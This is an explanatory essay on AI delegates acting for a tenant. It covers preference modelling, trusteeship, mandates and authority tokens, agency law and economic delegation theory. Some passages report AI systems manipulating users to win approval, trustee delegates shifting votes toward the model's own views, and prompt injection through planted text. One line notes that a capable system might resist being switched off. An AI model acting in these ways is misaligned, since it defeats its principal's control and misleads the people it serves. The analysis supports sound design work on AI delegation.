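Here $U(c)$ is the value a person expects from option $c$, and $\beta$ is how reliably she picks the better option. But $\beta U$ equals $(-\beta)(-U)$, so the same choices also fit someone who wants the opposite and reliably chooses badly. We can rule that person out by common sense, but common sense helps less in ordinary cases. If the tenant has renewed her lease three times without haggling, she may have thought the rent fair, or she may hate arguments and be delighted to have a delegate haggle for her.

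Finally, a developer can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples. These usually come from many people, so the model learns how people like the tenant tend to answer. This works best for questions that others have already answered, which are unlikely to include questions about her building's insulation scheme.

### How accurate are these pictures?

The best-known test began in 2024 with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. Participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. A language model then used each person's interview to predict their other answers. The first version of the paper reported 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. This accuracy was measured relative to how consistently people repeated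 their own answers two weeks later.

The current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives the raw figures.

| Basis for the prediction | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
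| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Both, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Relative accuracy makes weak predictions look good. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores about 75% (59.3 ÷ 79.5), although it uses no information about the individual. A better measure is the share of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% that a method closes. Demographic facts close about 5% of it, while the interview and survey together close about two thirds.

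That is real knowledge of individuals, and it doesn't require the full two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

Predictions were much worse for the economic games, in which players decided, for instance, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on interviews and surveys missed by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everybody missed by 0.28, and the players' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The simulated players also stayed closer than real people to the choices that earn the most money. These games are artificial, but they are closer than an attitude survey to what a delegate does when it bargains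 over rent.

Peng, Gui and colleagues ran a broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), with less encouraging results. They built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then put new questions to people and twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. The twins' answers were 74.8% accurate, measured by how close they came to the person's own answers on each scale. Models given only demographic facts scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

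The correlation between people and their twins averaged 0.20, which means the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. Demographics alone gave a correlation of 0.15, so the 500 answers added only a little.

Newer models may explain part of the difference between the two studies. One fault Peng and colleagues found was that twins resembled a generic respondent more than their own human. Park and colleagues found the same fault in simulations based on demographics, but those based on interviews and surveys matched the person 73% of the time and the generic respondent 64%. However, Peng's questions were also further from what the twins had been told, and a delegate will often face unfamiliar questions. If the tenant is easy to reach and the vote matters, asking her is much better than relying on a prediction that is wrong about one time in four.

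### Matching an average and matching a person

A model can predict a whole population well with almost no information about anyone in it. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that is small enough to run on a laptop and uses no interviews or records of individuals. On opinion surveys, about 6% of its answers would have to change for their distribution to match the real one.

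In the tenant's building, suppose 24 of the 40 households favour insulation and 16 oppose it. A model that assigns 24 yes votes and 16 no votes at random gets the total right, but it gets each household right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Opposite errors cancel in the total, but that doesn't help the tenant if her delegate casts her one vote wrongly. A company that sells delegates should therefore test them against individual customers, because good election forecasts would not be evidence that its product can represent any one person.

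### Her wishes or her interests

Even a perfect prediction of the tenant's vote would leave open whether her delegate should follow it. An instructed delegate would, and a trustee might not. In one version of the experiment that Fulay and colleagues ran with fictional voters, the trustee chose the option with the higher weighted total:

$$U = \alpha\,u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}.$$

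Here $\alpha$ is the weight on short-term benefit. Suppose a model scores insulation at 30 points in the short term and 80 in the long term, and scores rejecting it at 60 and 50. The trustee votes for insulation if $\alpha$ is below 0.5 and against it if $\alpha$ is above 0.5. Whoever sets $\alpha$ decides the tenant's vote, and the scores are the model's guesses.

On issues where experts disagree, weighting the long term raised agreement with the model's own default position from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. The change was mostly among voters who disagreed with the models. Agreement rose from 19% to 62% for Republican profiles and fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic ones. It also changed much more for profiles with incomes under $50,000 than for those above $100,000.

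On issues where experts do agree, such as vaccination, trustees mostly moved toward the experts. But every model's default already matched the expert view on those issues, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees reasoned well about a voter's interests or just returned to the model's own opinion. The starting figures are also uncertain, because GPT-4o wrote the voters' biographies and the models guessed their votes, so some of those Republicans may be stereotypes.

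A trustee is easier to defend when the principal has asked for one and stated its goal. If the tenant tells her delegate to vote for whatever costs her least over ten years, she can check its calculations afterwards. If she only tells it to do what is best for her, she has nothing to check its vote against. Fulay and colleagues likewise want any deference to the model's judgement to be explicit.

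### Questions that shape the answers

Preference elicitation is the systematic questioning of people to find out what they want. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) notes that software often chooses each question based on the previous answers. That saves time, but it also gives the software influence over what the person thinks about. A tenant could answer no to "Would you pay £20 more a month for insulation?" and yes to "Would you like lower heating bills?", even though both questions are about the same scheme.

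*Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that people partly construct their preferences during such exchanges. In that case, the tenant may have had no view on insulation until the delegate asked. The delegate could ask the question both ways. If her answer flips, she hasn't made up her mind, and the delegate should give her the facts and leave the vote to her.

### When influence pays

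A delegate may ask a biased question by accident, but training it to earn approval also gives it an incentive to influence its principal, because some people are easier to please than others. Carroll and colleagues model this problem with a person who, at each step $t$, is in a state $\theta_t$ that includes her preferences, beliefs and mood. That state determines the reward $R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$ that she assigns to the AI system's action $a_t$, and the action can change her state at the next step.

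In one example, an AI system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob rates being left alone at 10 points and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state. Over two steps, the total scores depend on whether they use the ratings Bob gives in his natural state or those he gives as a believer.

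| Who judges both steps | Leave Bob alone twice | Show him conspiracy theories twice |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 + 10 = 20 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 − 100 = −200 |

If the final Bob is the judge, turning him into a believer raises the total at once. If Bob judges each step as it happens, turning him into a believer doesn't raise the total over two steps, but over three it raises it from 30 to 100. Carroll and colleagues compare the common method of training chatbots on human ratings to the second row, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

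If the system trusted the original Bob, and he had been a believer at the start, it would work to keep him one even if he later changed his mind. Making the system shortsighted doesn't reliably help either, since clickbait brings immediate reward.

The same numbers describe Diana, who is on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but is glad of the nudge once she has exercised. Many people would approve of this nudge and object to what happened to Bob, even though the two cases are mathematically identical. A formula that uses only the rewards can't treat them differently, so someone has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

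Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives. Each either allowed influence that seems objectionable or was too cautious to be much use. The most cautious one permits an action only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no AI system. In Bob's and Diana's cases, the system would have to do nothing. These are toy examples with invented rewards, so they prove that the incentive can exist but don't show how often real systems act on it.

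### What 1.5 million conversations show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers work at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, so an AI classifier mostly rated each conversation's potential for these problems.

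Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as when Claude confirms a user's delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would mean about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software.

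In 0.018% of conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it, and some wrote "It wasn't me". The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret a message have little reason to tell the chatbot. A delegate that sent such messages itself would remove the user's last chance to notice that they sounded wrong.

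Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down to see whether users liked these exchanges. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average, and this held across subjects. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users had acted against their values, but this was to be expected because the classifier often identified those cases by the user's regret.

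We would expect this pattern if approval in the moment is a poor guide to what people later endorse, but it doesn't prove that the influence caused the approval. Only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Some may want to be told what to do, and Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Still, this is a strong reason not to train a delegate on immediate approval alone. The researchers also tested a model of the kind that scores replies during training. It sometimes gave a higher score to the disempowering reply, even though it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

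### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these difficulties come from treating preferences as the thing to satisfy. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, which the preferences alone don't record. The tenant may oppose the insulation because money is tight this year or because she distrusts the builder. If the residents' association changes builders, a delegate that knows only that she prefers "no" can't tell whether to change her vote. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also objects that a ranking of options contains no reasons. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), training on feedback also treats deep moral commitments and passing tastes alike.

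People may also have no ranking to discover. The tenant might be unable to say how much rent living near her mother is worth, and a delegate that assigns a number has invented it. When a person's preferences change, a delegate that aims only to satisfy them has no basis for choosing between the old ones and the new ones. Yet *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

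Instead of matching preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. They accept that matching preferences is adequate for narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality.

One reply is that the mathematics of rewards is more flexible than the critics suggest. Micah Carroll, who worked on both 2024 papers, and his co-authors on the earlier one argue that a reward function can represent instructions, well-being or social norms as well as preferences. It can represent any desired behaviour if it includes enough of the history. This answers the objection that rewards can't express a richer standard, but it doesn't help anyone choose one.

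A more serious objection is that someone has to interpret a role. Once a delegate may depart from what its principal says she wants, its maker's views can influence that interpretation, as they seem to have done with the trustees. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz has raised a related worry that companies could use advisers built around a person's aspirations to manipulate that person. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that such a design should rule out outside interference if its makers keep to it. However, the user can rarely check whether they do.

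Role standards are most convincing when they govern conduct that people can check. A standard could require the tenant's delegate to record her view of the insulation in her own words before it offers an opinion, and to tell her when it is trying to change her mind. If she switches from no to yes after seeing the heating figures, she can look back at what persuaded her. She would still need another source to find out whether the delegate had left out figures that supported her original view.

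## How is a delegate's authority set, limited and withdrawn?

The tenant still has to decide what a delegate may do for her, however well it knows her. She does this in a mandate, which states the scope, limits and end date of the delegate's authority. Mateescu (2026) argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that this authority must come from a deliberate choice about particular activities, and that default settings or a click on a provider's general terms are not enough.

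### Writing the mandate

For the lease, a mandate might look like this.

| Part | What the tenant decides | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate the renewal of this flat's lease | Mostly the delegate's own reading of her instructions |
| Decisions | Exchange offers, but leave acceptance to her | The landlord's system accepts only her signature |
| Money | Offer at most £1,250 a month | Her software blocks higher offers |
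| Information | Read the current lease, but not her bank statements | File permissions |
| End date | 30 June, unless she stops it sooner | The permission expires |

She would probably just write, "Negotiate my renewal, don't go above £1,250 and keep my finances private." South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, consider such instructions too unreliable to be the only safeguard. A model can misread them, and an outsider can mislead it by planting text in a message or web page, an attack called prompt injection. The paper recommends relying mainly on exact rules that ordinary software enforces, such as which files the delegate can open. An AI model could translate her sentence into rules for her to check.

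The translation can introduce errors. "Keep my finances private" might become a rule that bans opening bank statements but leaves her salary visible in old emails, and she would have to notice the gap. South and colleagues leave the reliability of this step to later research.

No mandate covers everything. If the landlord offers £1,200 without the parking space, the rent is within her limit, but she may never have considered losing the space. Kolt explains that under the common law, an agent is expected to interpret instructions in line with what the principal reasonably wants, and sometimes to ask. A delegate should ask when the likely benefit outweighs the disruption to her. South and colleagues suggest requiring approval by default for anything the rules neither allow nor forbid.

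The answer should also depend on whether she can undo the action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends stricter controls on irreversible steps. The delegate can draft a notice to leave the flat, but it should ask her before sending it.

### Proving authority to the landlord

The landlord's system has to know whom the delegate represents. South and colleagues propose extending the technology that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another:

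1. The tenant signs in with an identity provider, which issues a signed digital token that identifies her.
2. She registers the delegate, which gets a token of its own. This identifies the software and can list its limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It states what the delegate may do, when the permission expires and where others can check whether she has revoked it.
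4. The landlord's system checks all three tokens before it negotiates.

The landlord's system has to prove its own authority in the same way. Otherwise a fraudster could pose as the landlord and collect her deposit.

These checks show that she granted the permission, but not that the delegate is doing what she wants. She also shouldn't put the whole mandate in the token. South and colleagues suggest telling the other side about an agent's goal and limits, which makes sense when the agent is booking a flight. But in a negotiation, a landlord who can see that her limit is £1,250 has little reason to accept less. Her own software should enforce the rent limit, and the token should show only that the delegate may exchange offers but not accept one. Some digital credentials support this by letting the holder reveal only selected items.

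### Paying the deposit

Once the tenant accepts the terms, the delegate may have to pay a deposit. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's permission as a signed mandate. The protocol ties the mandate to the transaction through a hash, a short code calculated from the transaction's contents. If someone changes the amount or the recipient, the hash no longer matches. The protocol also returns a receipt.

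Someone could use a genuine mandate twice, so researchers have proposed an extension that makes each mandate valid only once. Simultaneous payments can also break a spending limit. Suppose the tenant allows £1,500 in total and two copies of her delegate each try to pay £1,000 at the same moment. Both payments are approved because nothing has been spent yet, and she ends up £500 over her limit. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving the money before issuing a single-use permission to pay. The second payment would then fail because only £500 would be available.

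### Handing work to other agents

The delegate might ask one agent to compare local rents and another to check the draft lease. Its authority should narrow with each handover. If $P_k$ is the set of permissions an agent holds and $N_{k+1}$ is the set the next job requires, the next agent should receive

$$P_{k+1} = P_k \cap N_{k+1},$$

meaning only the permissions that appear in both sets. The agent comparing rents needs public listings and the size of the flat. It doesn't need the tenant's emails, her rent limit or the power to make offers. Its permission should also expire no later than the delegate's. Budgets need an extra rule, because a delegate with £100 to spend could give £100 to each of two agents without either one exceeding the original limit. It has to divide the money between them.

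If the delegate passes on all its permissions, hidden text in a property listing could cause the rent-comparison agent to reveal her limit or make an offer in her name. With narrow permissions, the same attack could do little more than spoil the comparison.

But narrow permissions don't prevent misunderstandings. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents tend to carry out any request that breaks no firm rule, so a small error about what someone wants can spread down a chain of agents. For example, the tenant wants a two-year lease because she values security. Her delegate asks another agent for "a firm two-year term", and that agent tells a third to delete the clause that would let her leave early. Every agent stayed within its permissions, but she can't end the lease early if she loses her job. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving her meaning, and errors were independent, four handovers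 would preserve it only about 81% of the time.

As a remedy, they propose that agents question ambiguous requests or ask to involve a person. They also propose handing over a task only if someone can check the result, and splitting it into smaller tasks if not. That suits a rent comparison, but a question like "is this lease fair?" is harder to split into parts that a program can verify. The proposals are a design and come without trials showing how often they would catch such errors.

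According to Kolt, the common law normally lets an agent appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach her. A mandate could follow this rule by listing the jobs that the delegate may pass on to subagents.

### Withdrawing authority

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a credential that names the owner and the agent, and states what the agent may do and for how long. The credential expires automatically, and the owner can revoke it earlier. Automatic expiry matters because people forget to turn agents off. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who compares forgotten agents to space junk.

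Early revocation works only if it reaches everyone who relies on the permission. If the landlord's system checks the token's signature but not whether the tenant has revoked it, the delegate can keep negotiating until the token expires. Making the delegate renew its token every hour would limit the delay to an hour. Any agents the delegate has hired must lose their permissions too. This is easy if their credentials depend on the delegate's, but not if the delegate gave them the tenant's password.

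The tenant also needs a record of what is still open, so that she or a new delegate can take over. The record should show each offer, the version of the mandate that allowed it and any approval she gave. South and colleagues' delegation token can include the address of a log where other services record their dealings with the delegate.

### What agency law adds

Suppose the delegate accepts £1,300 a month despite its instructions. It has no actual authority to do so, because the tenant never gave it that power. But the common law also recognises apparent authority, which exists when something the principal said or did leads the other side to reasonably believe that the agent can act for her. If the tenant had told the landlord that her delegate would "settle the lease", she might owe the higher rent. Apparent authority can outlast actual authority, so she should also tell the landlord when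 she dismisses the delegate. A token stating that the delegate cannot accept offers would help her, because the landlord could hardly claim to have believed that it could.

A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the principal. Software is not a legal person and has no money, so the tenant would have to pursue the provider, whose terms may limit what it owes her. People who use AI to deal with others can't easily blame the software either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

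Agents also owe their principals honesty, relevant information and loyalty. Kolt finds that the usual ways of enforcing such duties suit AI badly:

- **Incentives:** Software doesn't normally care about bonuses or fines. Giving it financial interests of its own would create the very conflict that agency law tries to prevent, and many of its failures come from incompetence, which pay can't fix.
- **Monitoring:** People can't keep up with AI agents, and AI systems that watch them may share their faults.
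- **Enforcement:** Prison and disgrace don't deter software. Switching it off may be expensive if important work depends on it, and a capable system might resist.

These objections apply more to the software than to the company that provides it. Providers care about money and their reputation, so making them liable, which Kolt includes among the remedies, could restore some of the missing incentives. But liability would not stop providers from earning money in ways that conflict with their users' interests.

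### Whom does the delegate serve?

The duty of loyalty forbids an agent from profiting from the principal's transactions, helping the other side, competing with the principal or using her confidential information for anyone else. Kolt points out that AI agents come from for-profit companies and don't show this loyalty by default. A company might also supply both the tenant's delegate and the landlord's.

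Some of the provider's influence comes from training. *Behavioural feasible set* tested whether business customers could get AI models to change their recommendations in 20 dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food company was rising but still within legal limits, and the company had to choose between continuing production and halting it to find the cause. The prompts then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. The table counts only cases in which the model had favoured the more cautious option before the pressure was added.

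| Model | Cases in which pressure reversed the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Llama, before the training that shapes its behaviour | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama, after that training | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two Llama versions are the best evidence that training caused the rigidity, because they share the same underlying design. Training also changed which group the models put first when they ranked those affected by a business decision. Shareholders came first in 69% of answers before training and 28% after, while customers rose from 8% to 42%.

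These were small models, since superseded, and the pressure was only a sentence or two. The public may also want a model to refuse to give way when the alternative is contaminated food. Still, customers couldn't choose these limits, which differed between providers. Neither GPT nor Claude reversed a recommendation in the dilemmas about honesty. A tenant whose delegate won't claim falsely to have another flat could face a landlord whose system will bluff.

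Kolt thinks AI agents shouldn't be loyal only to their users, because that could harm everyone else. But a provider could use the same argument to justify limits that serve its own business. A public rule against lying that applies to every customer is much easier to defend than a hidden preference for landlords who pay the provider.

When OpenAI launched purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee for each completed sale and said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. Such a fee gives the provider a reason to favour sellers who pay, though it doesn't prove that the advice is biased.

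Suppose the tenant's landlord pays her delegate's provider 2% of the first year's rent. The provider earns £288 if she agrees to £1,200 a month and £276 if she gets it down to £1,150. It gains only £12 from the higher rent, but it loses the whole commission if she moves to a building that pays none. So the greater danger is that the delegate will discourage her from leaving.

Kolt suggests requiring agents to disclose conflicts of interest, and perhaps presuming that an agent is disloyal unless it can show how its actions served the user. A persuasive explanation would be weak evidence, since AI systems can argue well for either side. An auditor could instead run the delegate many times on the same flats, changing only which landlord pays commission. If the delegate recommended a flat more often when its landlord paid commission, the tenant would have good reason to use another provider.

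### What people want to keep for themselves

Even a loyal delegate might do things that its principal would rather do herself. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each considered one task from each of nine areas of life and rated how much of it AI should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) scored highest, and mental health and emotional support scored lowest (1.51). Across all nine areas, people wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%, but for mental health and emotional support, 32% wanted no AI.

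People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less automation, even after the researchers adjusted for trust, expected savings and other factors. Privacy concerns made no clear difference after the same adjustment. Better security alone may therefore not persuade people to hand over tasks they value doing.

The survey is weaker evidence that most people want to keep final approval. Only 8.8% of the usable written answers included an explicit request for review, approval or another form of control. The question was how the AI should do the task, so people who didn't mention approval may still have wanted it. The tasks were also hypothetical, and respondents were unusually familiar with AI. A provider would do better to ask each user which decisions they want to keep than to assume everyone wants the same mandate.

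## When is it rational to delegate to an agent whose values differ from yours?

People often hire agents whose interests differ from their own. A financial adviser charges fees that the client would rather not pay, but she may still end up richer than if she had invested alone. A user could likewise benefit from an AI delegate whose provider earns commission. Economists and philosophers have modeled when an agent's knowledge makes up for its different values.

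### How much bias is worth accepting?

Most economic work on this question starts from a model that Bengt Holmström developed in the 1970s. Suppose the residents of the tenant's building ask an AI delegate to decide how much to spend on each repair. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10,000. The delegate can work it out from the surveyor's report, which the residents can't follow. But its provider earns commission from builders, and the delegate always aims to spend £2,000 more than the right amount.

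In units of £10,000, let $\theta$ be the right amount and $y$ the amount spent. The residents lose $(y-\theta)^2$, so missing by £2,000 is four times as bad as missing by £1,000. The delegate's favourite amount is $\theta + b$, where the bias $b$ is 0.2. If it has a free hand, the residents lose $b^2$, or 0.04, on every repair. If they decide without it, the best they can do is spend £5,000 each time, with an expected loss of

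$$\int_0^1 \left(\tfrac12-\theta\right)^2 d\theta = \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 0.083.$$

So the residents should delegate if $b^2$ is less than 1/12, which means a bias below about 0.29. They are better off with an agent who overspends by up to about £2,900 a repair than they would be guessing for themselves.

The residents can do better still with a spending cap. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the best cap as $1-b$, which is £8,000 here. The delegate spends the full £8,000 whenever a repair needs £6,000 or more, and those repairs need £8,000 on average. The cap is therefore what the residents would choose if they knew only that the delegate wanted to spend at least that much. A £10,000 repair is now underfunded by £2,000, but in this model that is no worse than overspending by £2,000. The expected loss falls to $b^2 - \tfrac43 b^3$, or about 0.029. With the best cap, some delegation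 is worthwhile for any bias below 0.5.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | Equivalent to missing every time by |
|---|---|---|
| Spend £5,000 on every repair | 0.083 | £2,890 |
| Ask the delegate for advice, then decide | 0.061 at best | £2,470 |
| Let the delegate decide | 0.040 | £2,000 |
| Let the delegate decide, up to £8,000 | 0.029 | £1,710 |

Asking the delegate for advice works surprisingly badly. If the residents subtracted £2,000 from every figure, the delegate would get its way by adding £4,000, and they would have to subtract more. In the end, the most it can credibly tell them is whether a repair needs less than £1,000. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that handing over the decision beats asking for advice unless the conflict is large compared with the principal's uncertainty, and that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless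 the conflict is extreme.

This complicates the common advice to keep a person in the loop, but it applies to an agent that shapes its proposals to get past the veto, not to one that reports honestly. A fixed cap also avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what the delegate proposes. With a known range of repairs and no possible disaster, a veto in this kind of model has little to protect against.

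*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which the principal should let the agent choose freely within a single range, and shows that these conditions hold when the principal's and agent's preferences are close enough. According to Kleiner, economists have used such results to explain spending caps for managers, price ceilings and maximum tariffs.

If only a few situations are possible, the best set of permitted choices has gaps that stop the agent from compromising. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, compare this to telling jurors not to convict on a lesser charge merely because they are unsure about a more serious one. They also find that, at intermediate levels of bias, the principal can do better with an agent who can't tell some situations apart than with a full expert. The less informed agent can't exploit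 the differences between those situations, so giving a biased delegate more information doesn't always help the person it acts for.

A little bias can be useful if the agent must make an effort to become informed. The principal can forbid the choice the agent would make in ignorance, which gives the agent a reason to find out more. Ball and Gao show that she loses less by doing this when the agent's favourite choice differs from her own, so depending on how much effort is needed, she may prefer a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one.

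This advice depends on knowing the bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average is still 0.2, but the expected loss from giving the delegate full discretion doubles to 0.08 because large errors count disproportionately. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models people who underestimate an AI system's bias. In the repairs example, residents who thought a bias of 0.4 was only 0.2 would expect to lose 0.04. They would delegate unless the effort of studying each repair themselves counted as a smaller loss. If they delegated, they would actually lose 0.16, nearly twice what they would lose by spending £5,000 on everything.

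### When would you hand over every decision?

A general assistant may face any kind of decision, from rent to medical appointments. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, analyse delegation to such an agent in terms of three things:

- accuracy, or how close its beliefs are to the truth;
- alignment, or how closely its values match the principal's;
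- reach, or the range of actions and situations open to it.

They begin with an agent that has the same values as the principal but different beliefs. Their example has two equally likely states. Suppose rents will either rise or fall next year, and the tenant can take a two-year or one-year lease. The two-year lease gains her 1 if rents rise and loses her 1 if they fall, and the one-year lease does the opposite. If she chooses by herself, either lease is worth 0 on average.

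If rents are going to rise, her delegate is 80% sure they will, so it values the two-year lease at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and takes it. If rents are going to fall, it is 90% sure they will, so it values the one-year lease at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and takes that. The delegate is never certain, but it chooses correctly in both cases because it always considers the true outcome more likely. Delegating is therefore worth 1 to her.

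Confidence without accuracy would do her harm. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, describe an "anti-expert" that is 80% sure of whichever state is false. It would choose the wrong lease every time and cost her 1. The same paper compares full deference to giving someone power of attorney, and proves what it requires. A principal totally trusts an expert if, for every quantity $X$ and every number $t$,

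$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t\big] \ge t.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}(X)$ is the expert's estimate of $X$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the principal's. So if she learns only that the expert's estimate is at least $t$, her own estimate must be at least $t$ too. Dorst and colleagues prove that she is willing to let the expert make every possible decision for her if and only if she totally trusts it.

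Nothing weaker than total trust is enough, because without it there is always some decision the tenant shouldn't delegate. Suppose that if she learned her delegate valued a parking space at £40 a month or more, she would expect it to be worth only £30. She shouldn't let the delegate choose between the space and a rent discount of just under £40 a month, because it would take the space exactly when she expects the discount to be better.

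Total trust doesn't require her to adopt the expert's exact probabilities, and the expert can be unsure of its own expertise. But total trust covers every subject, and few experts deserve trust that broad. Dorst and colleagues point out that someone may defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas.

Herrmann and colleagues then let values differ as well. They prove that a principal can be willing to hand over every decision only if the agent is almost perfectly aligned with her. Let $[\omega]$ stand for what she would learn by discovering the agent's exact beliefs and values, let $u$ be her own values, and let $V_\omega$ be the agent's. Then for any two actions $f$ and $g$,

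$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big(u(f)\mid[\omega]\big) > \mathbb{E}_\pi\big(u(g)\mid[\omega]\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_\omega\big(V_\omega(f)\big) > \mathbb{E}_\omega\big(V_\omega(g)\big).$$

In words, if she would prefer $f$ to $g$ once she knew exactly how the agent thinks, the agent must prefer $f$ too. The proof shows that if they disagree, there is a decision she would regret delegating. It constructs two plans that differ only in the circumstances where she and the agent disagree, with one plan leading to $f$ and the other to $g$. The agent picks the plan that is worse for her, and because the plans are otherwise identical, nothing offsets her loss. This works only because the theorem assumes that such mixed plans are always available. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and values.

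The condition ignores how much is lost when the two disagree, so the result is less alarming than it may seem. Suppose a delegate values a quiet street at £1 a month more than the tenant does. It will choose wrongly between some pair of flats, so she can't be willing to give it every decision, but no such mistake can cost her more than £1 a month. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that any delegate will be right for every conceivable decision, but it doesn't show that handing over most of one's affairs would go badly.

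### Why a narrower task allows more disagreement

If the delegate makes only one kind of decision, the principal can disagree with it and still want to use it. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, someone thinks rain is 50% likely. She will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price $x$ she doesn't know yet. Her agent is badly underconfident. It puts the chance of rain at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when there will be none.

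The agent buys the ticket if the price is below its stated probability. The table compares the average profit from three ways of using the agent at different prices. The original example does not include the last column.

| Price of the ticket | She decides alone | The agent decides | She hears its forecast, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

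At every price, letting the agent decide is at least as good as deciding alone, but she and the agent still disagree in some cases. At a price of 0.9, the agent won't buy the ticket if it forecasts a 60% chance of rain. She would want the ticket if she heard that forecast, because she knows that when this agent forecasts 60%, rain is certain.

Here she does best by hearing the forecast and deciding for herself, whereas the residents did worse by asking for advice than by delegating. The cases differ in why the agent is wrong. She can correct for an agent that only misjudges how sure to be, but if the agent has aims of its own, her corrections give it a reason to distort its advice. So it helps to know which kind of error an AI system makes before choosing whether to use it as an adviser or a delegate.

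### When the agent can do things you can't

An agent with greater reach than its principal also faces different problems. The tenant might view five flats in a weekend, while her delegate can contact every landlord in the city. Herrmann and colleagues isolate this effect with two people, Alice and Bob, who have the same beliefs and values. Each opens a box only if its contents are worth at least 0 on average.

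| Box | Possible contents | Average | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both, but neither does |
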